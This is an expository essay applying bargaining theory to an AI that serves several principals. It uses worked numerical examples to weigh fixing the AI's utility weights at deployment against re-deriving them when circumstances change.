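# Fixed or renegotiated weights for an AI that serves several principals

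## How an AI weighs several principals, and when the weights are set

An AI system can act for several parties, called principals, at once. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives three examples: an office assistant controlled by a whole team, a group of household robots that serve a family, and a web security system shared by several companies or nations. Principals want different things, so the AI will eventually have to do something that suits one better than another. A standard approach is to give each principal a numerical weight and have the AI choose whatever maximizes the weighted total of their interests.

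The principals and the developer can set those weights once, when the AI goes into service, or have them worked out again whenever circumstances change. The choice affects whether principals will share an AI at all. Critch and Russell had in mind a case where two nations that cannot agree on how a jointly owned system should behave may each build their own, under time pressure and with less attention to safety.

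Most of the concepts come from bargaining theory, a branch of economics that is much older than the AI systems in question.

### Utilities, feasible outcomes and disagreement

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal likes better. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded modern bargaining theory, used a version that also covers gambles, so a fair coin toss between two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs. A principal's preferences do not determine these numbers uniquely, because multiplying them all by ten or adding five to each leaves them describing the same preferences. This matters for weights because a weight multiplies a number whose unit is arbitrary.

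A policy is a complete plan of what the AI will do in every situation. Each policy gives each principal some expected utility, so with two principals a policy is a point on a graph, with one principal's utility on each axis. The feasible set is the collection of all such points. Critch and Russell assume that the AI can also pick a policy at random at the start and then stick with it. Any point on a straight line between two feasible points is then feasible too, which makes the set convex.

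A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better for one principal without doing worse for another. The points for these policies form the Pareto frontier, the outer edge of the feasible set. Pareto-optimality rules out waste but little else. Moulin (2002) points out in *Cardinal Welfarism* that giving everything to a single person is typically Pareto-optimal.

Bargaining theory uses a reference point to choose among the points on the frontier. This disagreement point, or threat point, lists the utilities the principals get if they fail to agree. Any one of them can bring about disagreement by refusing, since an agreement needs everyone's consent. A principal's outside option is what it can secure by leaving the joint arrangement. With two principals, the disagreement point and the outside options often coincide, since one departure ends the arrangement. With three or more, they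 can differ, because the others may carry on, or several may leave together and set up their own arrangement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of cooperation between agents with no causal contact, describes this as a real limitation of the standard model, in which either everyone agrees or bargaining fails altogether.

### Two principals and one computer

Suppose principals A and B share one unit of computing power, and the AI divides it. If A gets a share s, B gets 1 − s. Each principal's utility is the square root of its share:

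u_A = √s and u_B = √(1 − s)

Because of the square root, early amounts add more utility than later ones. A quarter of the unit is worth 0.5 to its owner, and the whole unit is worth only 1. Whenever the AI allocates all the computing power, u_A² + u_B² = 1, so the Pareto frontier is a quarter of a circle with radius 1. If A and B fail to agree, the machine is idle and neither gets anything, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

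### Three bargaining solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one outcome. Three such rules recur in the debate about weights. If d_A and d_B are the utilities of A and B at the disagreement point, then A's gain from agreeing is u_A − d_A.

The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the gains, among outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point:

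maximise (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, also uses the best result each principal could hope for. Let m_A be the highest utility A could get from any outcome that still leaves B at d_B or better, and define m_B likewise. The solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which both principals get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

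(u_A − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (m_B − d_B)

The egalitarian solution, which goes back to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, is the efficient outcome with equal gains:

u_A − d_A = u_B − d_B

In the computing example, all three solutions give A and B half the computing power and a utility of √0.5, or about 0.707, each. The Nash product, √(s(1 − s)), is largest at s = 1/2. Each principal can reach a utility of at most 1, so equal fractions of the largest gain mean equal utilities, as do equal gains.

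They coincide because the problem is symmetric, and they differ when it is not. In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) works through several variants of a problem in which the European Union (E) and a candidate country (C) bargain over a tariff. One variant is mathematically identical to the computing example. In another, E's utility rises linearly while C's still follows the square root. In a third, both utilities are linear, but E's is measured in units half the size, so every number for E doubles.

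| Solution | Both square-root | E straight-line, C square-root | Both straight-line, E's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.67, 0.58 | 1, 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.62 | 1, 0.5 |
| Egalitarian | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.67, 0.67 |

(Utilities for E, then C.)

In the middle column, each side could reach at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal utilities, while the Nash solution favours E. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of the Nash solution to react more strongly when one side has a bargaining advantage.

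In the last column, E's utilities are doubled, which doesn't change E's preferences. The tariff stays at one half under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but rises to two thirds under the egalitarian solution, which is worse for E. Rachmilevitch (2012) explains in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the first two solutions use utilities only to record preferences, while the egalitarian solution makes sense only if one unit of utility for E is comparable with one unit for C. Principals who adopt the egalitarian solution must therefore agree on units first.

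The solutions also rest on different principles. Nash proved that his is the only one that is Pareto-optimal, treats symmetric parties alike, ignores the choice of units, and stays the same when unchosen outcomes are removed from the feasible set. The last requirement has drawn most of the criticism. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, restate the main complaint: if the removed outcomes were mostly good for one party, it is not obvious why the compromise should stay the same. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required that a party never lose when the feasible set grows but the other party's best possible result is unchanged. The egalitarian solution satisfies a stronger condition, that no enlargement of the set ever hurts anyone, but it depends on the choice of units.

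### From a bargain to a set of weights

A bargaining solution returns an outcome, and an AI that maximises a weighted sum needs weights. The sum is

w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B

where w_A and w_B are the weights. What connects the two is a result that Critch and Russell call the Polytope Lemma: a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. (The borderline case of a zero weight needs some care, since an AI that gives a principal no weight has no reason to avoid wasting that principal's utility.) So whatever efficient outcome the principals agree on, there are weights that will make the AI choose it. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi leads to the same weighted sum from a different direction, and it too leaves the choice of weights open.

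The weights come from the slope of the frontier. Take the agreed point and move a tiny distance along the frontier, so that A loses a little and B gains a little. If the agreed point maximises the weighted sum, the move must leave the sum unchanged to a first approximation, or else a step one way or the other would raise it. So w_A times A's loss equals w_B times B's gain, and

w_A / w_B = (B's gain) / (A's loss)

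At a point where the AI could give B two units of utility by taking one from A, A's weight must be twice B's. On the quarter circle of the computing example, the ratio of A's weight to B's is u_A / u_B. The two utilities are equal at the agreed point, so the weights are equal too, and each is one half if they sum to 1.

For the Nash solution there is a shortcut. Along the frontier at the Nash point, a small change in A's utility times B's gain exactly offsets the matching change in B's utility times A's gain; otherwise the product could still grow. Hence

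w_A is proportional to 1 / (u_A − d_A), and w_B to 1 / (u_B − d_B)

The reason is in Nash's proof, which rescales both utilities so that each principal's gain at the solution is 1, then shows that no feasible point has an unweighted sum above 2. The solution therefore maximises the sum of the rescaled utilities as well as their product. Rescaling divides each principal's original utility by that principal's gain at the solution, so the weight is 1 divided by that gain.

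Under this formula, the principal who gains less in the bargain gets the larger weight. The weight is closer to an exchange rate between the principals' utilities than to a measure of how well each has done, and it depends on the units. If A's utility is recorded in numbers ten times as large, A's Nash weight falls to a tenth and the AI's behavior stays the same. Weights that the principals write down at deployment are therefore meaningless unless they also write down the utility functions, including their units.

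How well weights represent a bargain depends on the shape of the frontier. On a smooth curve like the quarter circle, each point matches exactly one ratio of weights, and vice versa. This one-to-one match fails where the frontier has corners or straight stretches, as two textbook cases show.

In Nash's paper, two people, Bill and Jack, barter nine small objects. The best trade by his criterion gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, so Jack's weight should be 2.4 times Bill's. But the solution is at a corner of the frontier, so any ratio between 2 and 3 produces the same trade, as one can check from Nash's table of values. An AI that revised Jack's relative weight from 2.1 to 2.9 would still choose that trade.

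In Moulin's case, by contrast, one set of weights fits several outcomes. Ann and Bob run two companies that share a shop, which they can set up in three ways. The set-ups bring Ann and Bob gains of (30, 0), (20, 30) and (0, 70), in thousands of dollars, measured from the worst sales figure each would have to accept. They can also split the season between set-ups. The Nash solution yields (17.5, 35) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about (16.1, 37.7). Both lie on the straight line between the second and third set-ups, and the slope of that line gives Ann twice Bob's weight. With those weights, the second set-up scores 2 × 20 + 30 = 70 and the third scores 2 × 0 + 70 = 70. An AI that knew only the weights would therefore be indifferent between all mixtures of the two, including the third set-up alone, which leaves Ann with no gain. The principals would have to record the agreed outcome, or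 a way of breaking ties, along with the weights.

Choosing weights by a neutral-looking formula instead of by bargaining can leave a party worse off than with no agreement, because a weighted sum takes no account of the disagreement point. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes this problem for a plain sum. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* makes the same objection to a more careful proposal, which scales the utilities so that each party's vary equally widely across the possible outcomes. In its counterexample, both parties get 0 if they simply pursue their own interests, but the scaled sum is largest at an outcome worth −1 to one and 3 to the other, so the first would do better to refuse. Deriving the weights from a bargaining outcome avoids this problem at the moment of agreement. It gives no protection afterwards, because an AI that keeps only the weights will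 behave the same way wherever the disagreement point later moves.

### A weight is not a share

It is tempting to read a weight of two thirds as a claim to two thirds of the resource. In the computing example, an AI that maximises w_A√s + w_B√(1 − s) gives A the share

s = w_A² / (w_A² + w_B²)

Equal weights give equal shares. Weights of two thirds and one third give A 80 per cent of the computing power and B 20 per cent, with utilities of about 0.89 and 0.45. If utility rose in a straight line with the share, equal weights would leave the AI indifferent between all divisions, and any difference in the weights would make it give all the computing power to the principal with the larger weight.

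Moulin's example of a shared radio shows that a person can have equal weight and still get nothing. Several people work in a room with one radio and five stations, and each likes exactly one station. Maximising the equally weighted sum of their utilities means playing the most popular station all day, so everyone else hears nothing they like. Maximising the product of their utilities instead gives each station airtime in proportion to its number of fans.

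Bargaining theorists also use "weight" for the exponent on each party's gain in the product that the weighted Nash solution maximizes. Nakada and Nakamura define this solution in its current form, and theorists usually interpret the exponents as bargaining power. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) shows that a party's bargaining power is proportional to its weight in the sum multiplied by its gain. In the computing example, weights in the sum with a ratio of 2 to 1 correspond to bargaining powers of 0.8 and 0.2. Equal bargaining power requires weight times gain to be the same for everyone, which is the Nash formula again. Two principals can therefore agree that they are equals and still have unequal multipliers in the AI's objective.

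### What it means to derive the weights again

People who propose to "re-derive" an AI's weights may have quite different procedures in mind.

A and B, or their representatives, may meet again to renegotiate the division, and the AI then receives the weights that match the new one. Alternatively, the AI may recompute the weights without a meeting. It measures the current disagreement point and feasible set, puts them into the Nash formula or another one, and adopts the resulting weights. The developer may also revise the priorities by retraining the system or changing its instructions, with or without the principals' agreement.

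Kıbrıs distinguishes two readings of a bargaining solution, which helps to separate renegotiation from recomputation. A solution can describe what negotiators will agree on, as Nash intended, or prescribe an outcome, as an arbitrator would. When principals renegotiate, the Nash formula is at best a forecast, and they may agree on something else. When the AI recomputes, it applies the formula as an arbitrator would, and the question is whether the principals have reason to accept the result. A developer's revision fits neither reading because it requires no bargain. Critch and Russell's model covers none of these three procedures, because it assumes that the principals choose a policy before the AI exists. They leave to future work the case in which principals continue to exercise control afterwards.

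Procedures also differ in what triggers them. The trigger may be a date (such as the end of each year), an event (such as a change in someone's outside options or in what the AI can bring about), or a demand by one principal. A date is hard to manipulate but may arrive when nothing has changed. An event is better targeted, but someone has to establish that it has happened. If principals can demand new weights, those who expect to gain will tend to do so when it suits them best. Any trigger can be combined with any procedure. For example, an AI might recompute the weights every January, or a developer might step in after one principal complains.

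Principals who are about to deploy a shared AI can set its weights in three ways. With fixed weights, they choose the numbers at deployment and the AI keeps to them whatever happens later. With re-derived weights, a bargaining rule computes new numbers from the current circumstances. With a pre-agreed adjustment rule, the principals adopt a formula at deployment that specifies how later events will change the weights.

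Re-derivation and an adjustment rule can look alike, since principals could agree at the start that the AI will recompute the Nash solution every year. But re-derivation treats each occasion as a new bargaining problem, using the current disagreement point and ignoring earlier terms. An adjustment rule is part of the original bargain and moves the weights from their current values. The principals judge the rule at deployment by what it gives each of them across all the futures they can foresee.

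## The case for fixing the weights at deployment

Supporters of fixed weights have two main arguments. First, an AI that ranks its options consistently, and sides with its principals whenever they all agree, has to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Second, as with insurance, principals who don't yet know how their circumstances will change can usually all expect to do better by settling the weights now than by bargaining again later.

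### Harsanyi's theorem

The coherence argument goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi had in mind an observer who judges what is best for a society. Here the AI takes the observer's place, and the principals are the society. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three premises:

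- Each principal's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The AI's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- The AI respects unanimity. If every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the AI. If at least one principal prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the AI prefers the first.

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require a ranking of lotteries with no cycles and no sudden jumps. They also require independence, which means that anyone who prefers lottery p to lottery q must still prefer p when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third lottery. Someone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility.

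The conclusion is that the AI's own utility, W, is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities plus a constant:

W = w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B + constant

The proof takes three steps. First, by the unanimity premise, two lotteries that give every principal the same expected utility must be equally good for the AI, so W depends only on the principals' utilities. Second, all parties evaluate a lottery by averaging, so a coin toss between two options is worth the average of the two to A, to B and to the AI. The same holds for other odds, so if the principals' utilities move any fraction of the way from one point to another, W must move the same fraction of the way. Such a function is a weighted sum plus a constant. Third, the weights must be positive, because the AI has to prefer whatever helps one principal and hurts nobody.

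The computing example from the previous section illustrates this averaging. Suppose the AI values an idle machine at 0 and giving the whole machine to A at w_A. Giving A a quarter of the machine and leaving the rest idle is worth 0.5 to A and nothing to B. A coin toss between giving A the whole machine and leaving it idle is worth the same to each of them. Both principals are indifferent between the two options, so the AI must be too. It values the toss at half of w_A, so it must value the quarter at half of w_A. It therefore cannot treat the first units of A's utility as mattering more than later ones.

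### From a single ranking to a whole policy

The theorem's premises do not involve time, so an AI could use equal weights in January, give A twice B's weight in July, and satisfy all three premises in both months. Constant weights follow only if we apply the theorem to complete policies, which cover every situation the AI might later face.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies Harsanyi's theorem to AI agents. The preferences are over entire courses of events that follow from a starting state and a policy, rather than over single outcomes. The theorem then gives one set of weights that applies to every state and policy.

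To see why the weights carry over to later decisions, suppose that some event will happen with probability p. Let a₁ and b₁ be the utilities that a plan gives A and B if it happens, and a₂ and b₂ their utilities if it doesn't. The plan's weighted sum is

p × (w_A a₁ + w_B b₁) + (1 − p) × (w_A a₂ + w_B b₂)

The AI's actions in one case have no effect on the other, so it can maximise each bracket separately, using the same weights in both. When the event happens, the AI keeps the weights it started with.

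This only works if A and B agree on p. If they don't, the probability no longer factors out of the bracket, and Critch and Russell show that the weights in a Pareto-optimal plan must change as evidence comes in. Different discount rates cause a similar problem. Both cases support a pre-agreed adjustment rule. Pitis suggests avoiding the first problem by using one set of probabilities for everybody, such as the AI's own. This is reasonable if the AI is better informed than its principals and they trust that it is.

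The AI must also still hold its original ranking in July. Pitis makes this a separate axiom, dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's preferences.

### The geometric argument

The Polytope Lemma from the previous section, which Critch and Russell prove geometrically, leads to the same weighted sum without any assumption about the AI's own preferences.

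If P is a Pareto-optimal point in the convex feasible set, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, then no point above and to the right of P is feasible, because it would be better for both principals. The feasible set and the quadrant of better points are therefore convex regions that don't overlap, so a straight line can separate them. The line must pass through P, where the two regions meet.

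The line can't slope upwards, since it would then cut into the quadrant, so it must slope downwards or be flat or vertical. All points on such a line have the same value of w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B, for some non-negative weights. Since the whole feasible set is on or below the line, no policy has a higher weighted sum than P.

The axes show expected utility over the whole life of the policy, so a single line with one slope covers every later situation. Principals who share beliefs and agree on an efficient plan have therefore already agreed on fixed weights, even if they bargained over the plan directly and never mentioned weights.

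### Which weights?

Both arguments leave the choice of weights open. Each point on the frontier has its own line, so a policy that weights A 99 times as heavily as B can be Pareto-optimal, just like one with equal weights.

Harsanyi's formula is no more specific, and its weights too are meaningless without the units of utility. Mononen repeats this long-standing criticism in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If two principals have identical preferences, the weights aren't unique even in fixed units, because the AI behaves the same way however it splits their combined weight. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the units so that all the weights are equal. This is always possible, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no premise of the theorem justifies it.

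In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) obtain equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which it makes no difference who receives which utility. This requires a way to compare A's gains with B's. Two companies that share an AI may have no agreed way to do that, and they may not regard themselves as equals anyway, for example if one paid for most of the system.

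The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices under risk and may not measure welfare. In the computing example, A's square-root utility makes A indifferent between a quarter of the machine for certain and an even chance of the whole machine. It doesn't follow that the first quarter does A as much good as the other three together. Mongin and Pivato treat this as a gap in the argument rather than a refutation, since further axioms could connect these utilities to welfare.

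Sen's objection is serious for anyone who wants the weighted sum to measure the total good of the principals. It matters much less if the weights result from a bargain, because a bargain depends on what each principal would accept, and utilities that record choices under risk are the right ones for that.

### Insurance against a change in bargaining power

A numerical example illustrates the insurance argument. A and B still share one unit of computing power, with utilities √s and √(1 − s), and get nothing if they fail to agree. This time, a fair coin will decide which of them gains an outside option worth 0.5, perhaps an offer from another provider. The other will still get nothing if the arrangement ends.

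With equal fixed weights, each principal gets half the machine and a utility of 0.707, however the coin lands. The winner has no reason to leave, since leaving would give it a utility of only 0.5.

Suppose instead that they apply the Nash solution after the toss, and A has won. The disagreement point is now (0.5, 0). If x is A's utility, B's is √(1 − x²), so the Nash solution maximises

(x − 0.5) × √(1 − x²)

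Setting the derivative to zero gives 2x² − 0.5x − 1 = 0, so x = 0.843. B gets 0.538. A now has about 71 per cent of the machine and 1.57 times B's weight. If B wins the toss, the figures swap. Before the toss, each therefore expects (0.843 + 0.538) / 2 = 0.690.

Both would therefore choose the fixed weights beforehand. The difference is small, but it is a pure loss, because nobody takes up the outside option and the machine is no less powerful than before. Each principal would value the renegotiation as much as a guaranteed 47.7 per cent of the machine, so the prospect of bargaining again leaves each of them worse off, as if they had lost about 2.3 per cent of the computing power.

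The Nash solution isn't especially bad in this respect.

| What happens after the toss | Winner | Loser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights stay fixed | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 0.826 | 0.564 | 0.695 |
| Nash solution | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.690 |
| Egalitarian solution | 0.911 | 0.411 | 0.661 |

Any rule that rewards the winner has the same effect. The two possible results are different points on the quarter circle, and their average is on the straight line between them, inside the curve. The further apart the two points are, the greater the loss.

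The value of the insurance therefore depends on how curved the frontier is. If both utilities rose linearly with the share of computing power, the frontier would be straight. The Nash solution would then give the winner 0.75 and the loser 0.25, for an average of 0.5, the same as an equal split. Risk-neutral principals would gain nothing from fixing the weights.

Choosing fixed weights is harder when the risk is one-sided. Suppose only A might gain the outside option, again with an even chance. If the principals bargain afterwards, A gets 0.775 on average and B gets 0.622. If they instead apply the Nash solution at the start, using the average disagreement point of (0.25, 0), A gets 0.772 and B gets 0.635, so A would slightly prefer to wait.

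*Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes a condition, disagreement point concavity, that rules this out. It requires that everyone do at least as well by settling immediately, on the basis of expected payoffs, as by waiting for the uncertainty to resolve. The Nash solution doesn't satisfy the condition here. The egalitarian solution does, with payoffs of 0.821 and 0.571 for an early settlement and 0.809 and 0.559 for a late one.

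Although A is reluctant to settle now, fixed weights that give A 0.780 and B 0.626 are better for both than bargaining later. To find these weights, the principals should use the results of waiting as their disagreement point, since waiting is what will happen if they fail to settle now. The early bargain therefore has to compensate A for giving up the chance of a stronger position.

### When computing becomes more useful to one principal

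The feasible set can change as well as the disagreement point. Suppose there are no outside options, but an even chance that a new application will make computing twice as useful to A, so that A's utility becomes 2√s.

If the principals wait to find out which case they are in, the Nash solution maximises √s × √(1 − s) in the ordinary case and 2√s × √(1 − s) in the other. The factor of 2 doesn't change the best s, so each principal gets half the machine in both cases. A's utility is 0.71 or 1.41, an average of 1.06, and B's is always 0.71.

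If they agree beforehand, they choose two shares for A at once, s₁ for the ordinary case and s₂ for the case where computing has become more useful. The expected utilities are

A: ½√s₁ + ½ × 2√s₂

B: ½√(1 − s₁) + ½√(1 − s₂)

Maximising the product of these two gives A about 31 per cent of the machine in the ordinary case and 64 per cent in the other.

| | A's share, ordinary case | A's share, twice as useful | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
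|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash agreement beforehand | 31% | 64% | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Nash agreement afterwards | 50% | 50% | 1.06 | 0.71 |

The agreement made beforehand corresponds to fixed weights of about 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Under these weights, A's share of the machine doubles when computing becomes twice as useful to A. Re-derived weights leave the shares unchanged. They start out equal, and the Nash formula then halves A's weight relative to B's, which exactly cancels the increase in usefulness.

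If the principals bargain after the event, the doubling only changes the units of A's utility, so it doesn't affect the Nash solution. The doubling matters if they bargain before the event, because A's utilities in the two cases are on the same scale and A can trade utility in one case for utility in the other.

The gain comes from trading across the two cases. Suppose each principal starts with half the machine in both cases. A gives up 0.03 of utility in the ordinary case, and B gains about 0.03. In return, B gives up 0.02 in the other case, and A gains about 0.04. Each is then about 0.01 better off over the two cases taken together. They can keep trading until the exchange rate between their utilities is the same in both cases, at which point one set of weights fits both. If they wait until they know which case they face, they can't make these trades, because only one case is left.

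The egalitarian solution gains more from early agreement, because equalizing utilities after the event would cut A's share to a fifth just when A can make the best use of the machine. Each principal gets an average utility of 0.80 if they agree afterwards and 0.84 if they agree beforehand.

Both principals have to stick to the plan. In the ordinary case, A would like to reopen the agreement, because A ends up with 0.55 and a new Nash bargain would give A 0.71. In the other case, B would like to reopen it.

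### Myerson's theorems on timing

In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved two general results about rules that pick one point from each feasible set. Both are about what happens when the principals apply such a rule before or after uncertainty is resolved.

Suppose the feasible set will turn out to be S or T, with even chances. A plan picks one point from S and one from T, and the expected utilities of all such plans form a third set, which one can write as ½S + ½T. The principals can apply their rule F to this combined set now, or to whichever of S and T they face later. The rule is linear if the timing makes no difference:

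F(½S + ½T) = ½F(S) + ½F(T)

and likewise for any other odds. Myerson's first theorem is that a linear rule that always picks Pareto-optimal points must be utilitarian. In this setting, that means it maximises a weighted sum with the same weights for every feasible set.

The trade in the last example explains why. If a rule picked points with different exchange rates in S and in T, the principals could both gain by giving way in one case in return for something in the other. The average of the two points would then fall short of the frontier of the combined set, and a Pareto-optimal rule applied early would have to pick something else. So the exchange rate must be the same everywhere. (Corners in the frontier complicate this sketch, but not the result.)

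The second theorem weakens linearity, a strong requirement, to concavity by changing "=" to "≥" for each principal. Each principal then does at least as well by agreeing early as by waiting, and all of them may do better. Myerson also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, Nash's condition that removing unchosen outcomes does not change the choice. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity, independence and Pareto-optimality together.

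The Nash solution meets the last two conditions, so it must violate concavity in some cases. The one-sided outside option above is an example, if one measures utilities as gains over the disagreement point. The result depends heavily on independence. *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* (Perles and Maschler, 1981) constructs another solution under which the parties always prefer an immediate agreement to waiting for a new feasible set. This solution is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, and is possible only because it gives up independence.

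I don't think these theorems require principals to be utilitarians. Linearity matters if they intend to apply the same rule repeatedly. If they apply a rule once, at deployment, to complete plans, then any efficient rule will give them fixed weights, as the Nash solution did in the doubling example. The theorems do count against reapplying a rule such as Nash's after each change and expecting the results to add up to an efficient plan.

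Principals who cannot compare their utilities can also use a utilitarian rule, the relative utilitarian solution. It scales each principal's utility so that the disagreement point is 0 and the best outcome is 1, then maximises the unweighted sum. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, derives it from a weaker form of linearity and finds that it is efficient over a lottery of future bargaining problems, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

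But the scale has to stay the same throughout. In the doubling example, A's best expected utility at the start is 1.5 and B's is 1, so the scaling gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6, almost exactly the Nash weights for the whole plan. If the principals rescaled after the event, they would again each get half the machine in both cases and lose the gain.

### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's premises cannot account for the value of fair chances. Mongin and Pivato describe his example. Suppose the AI has one indivisible item to give to one of two principals, A and B, and the item is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. With equal weights, giving it to A, giving it to B, and tossing a coin all score 1, so the AI is indifferent between them. Diamond thought the toss was plainly better than giving the item to A outright, because it gives B a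 "fair shake".

An AI that agreed with Diamond would violate Harsanyi's second premise. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two results, so it can't be higher than both. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, notes that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select the coin toss, as Diamond would, and concludes that neither solution is rational in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense.

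Mongin and Pivato distinguish two replies in Harsanyi's 1975 answer. One is that a social observer should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen noted that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what those standards are.

The other reply, from Harsanyi, is that before A and B came to be who they are, a "great lottery of life" could have put either person in either position, so B has already had a fair chance and the coin adds nothing. Later work by Grant and colleagues disputes this by treating a lottery over who one will be differently from a lottery over what one will get. For a shared AI, Harsanyi's reply seems weak to me in any case. Two companies that deploy a system together already know which company they are, and the one that loses the item is unlikely to be consoled by the thought that it might have been the other.

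Peitler's more practical defence is that the coin's appeal comes from things the example is supposed to exclude. People may care about the procedure itself, in which case a public coin toss gives them more utility than a secret one. A coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. All three reasons are compatible with Harsanyi's axioms. If one imagines a secret toss by an arbitrator known to be unbiased, much of the intuition goes away, though perhaps not all.

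Other economists accepted Diamond's intuition and changed the formula. In Mongin and Pivato's account, Epstein and Segal (1992) add squares and products of expected utilities to the weighted sum. A simple case, with expected utilities U_A and U_B, is U_A + U_B + U_A × U_B. Giving the item to either principal outright scores 1, and the coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. An AI with this objective has to keep a record that it has already tossed the coin. Otherwise, tossing again will score higher than handing over the item.

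Diamond's objection is weaker against the geometric argument, which assumes nothing about the AI's own preferences. The coin toss is a Pareto-optimal policy, so some fixed weights must support it, and equal weights do. Equal weights also support giving the item to A outright, so the principals have to write the coin toss into the agreement as a tie-breaking rule. With that rule, fixed weights are compatible with fair chances.

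Concern about unequal results is harder to accommodate. Fair chances are a matter of equality ex ante, before the uncertainty is resolved, but one can also care about equality ex post, after it is resolved. Mongin and Pivato give an example with two equally likely states. Under one plan the principals get 9 and 81, and the state determines who gets which. Under another they get 25 and 64, again depending on the state. Both principals prefer the first plan because it gives each an expected utility of 45, compared with 44.5 under the second. But if social welfare in each state is the sum of the square roots of the utilities, a measure that favours equality, the second plan scores 13 and the first 12.

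The doubling example has the same structure. Under the plan agreed beforehand, A and B get 0.55 and 0.83 in the ordinary case, and 1.60 and 0.60 in the other. If they bargain afterwards, they get 0.71 each in the ordinary case, and 1.41 and 0.71 in the other. Bargaining afterwards gives more equal results in both cases and scores slightly higher on average on the square-root measure (1.856 against 1.848), even though both principals expect to do better under the plan agreed beforehand.

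Grant, Kajii, Polak and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, compare a family of rules that evaluates each person's expected utility first with a family that evaluates the distribution of results first. They prove that, given certain technical assumptions, only utilitarian rules belong to both. Principals who want the AI to limit inequality in the results, whatever the chances were beforehand, therefore have a reason to reject fixed weights, and the insurance argument doesn't answer it. If they reject fixed weights for this reason, the AI will sometimes follow a plan that every one of them expected to be worse.

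## The case for re-deriving the weights when circumstances change

The insurance argument covers only changes that the principals foresaw. A shared AI may run for years, and its principals will go through some changes that none of them foresaw.

Supporters of re-derivation argue that a weight is an exchange rate at one point on one frontier, and that the principals accepted the weight because they accepted that point. If the frontier or the disagreement point moves, the old weights may produce a division that nobody agreed to.

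### Equal weights after an unforeseen change

In a variant of the doubling example, nobody foresees the change. A and B have agreed to split the machine evenly, and the developer has given the AI matching weights of one half each. Then a new application makes computing twice as useful to A.

The AI now maximises

½ × 2√s + ½ × √(1 − s)

which is largest at s = 0.8. A gets 80 per cent of the machine, and B's utility falls from 0.707 to 0.447. B has lost more than a third of its utility through a change that only made the machine more valuable. The AI could have left B at 0.707 and doubled A's utility to 1.414, or raised both principals to 0.894.

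| | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | Weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Fixed equal weights | 80% | 1.789 | 0.447 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Egalitarian | 20% | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.20, 0.80 |

Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the doubling counts only as a change of units, so the split stays even and A gets the whole benefit of the new application. The egalitarian solution requires agreed units, but it shares the benefit. A needs only a fifth of the machine to reach 0.894, which leaves the rest for B.

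Larger changes make the problem worse. If computing becomes k times as useful to A, fixed equal weights give A a k² / (k² + 1) share of the machine, and B's utility falls to 1 / √(k² + 1). For k = 10, A gets 99 per cent of the machine and B's utility is about 0.10. Under the Nash solution, B's utility stays at 0.707 for any k.

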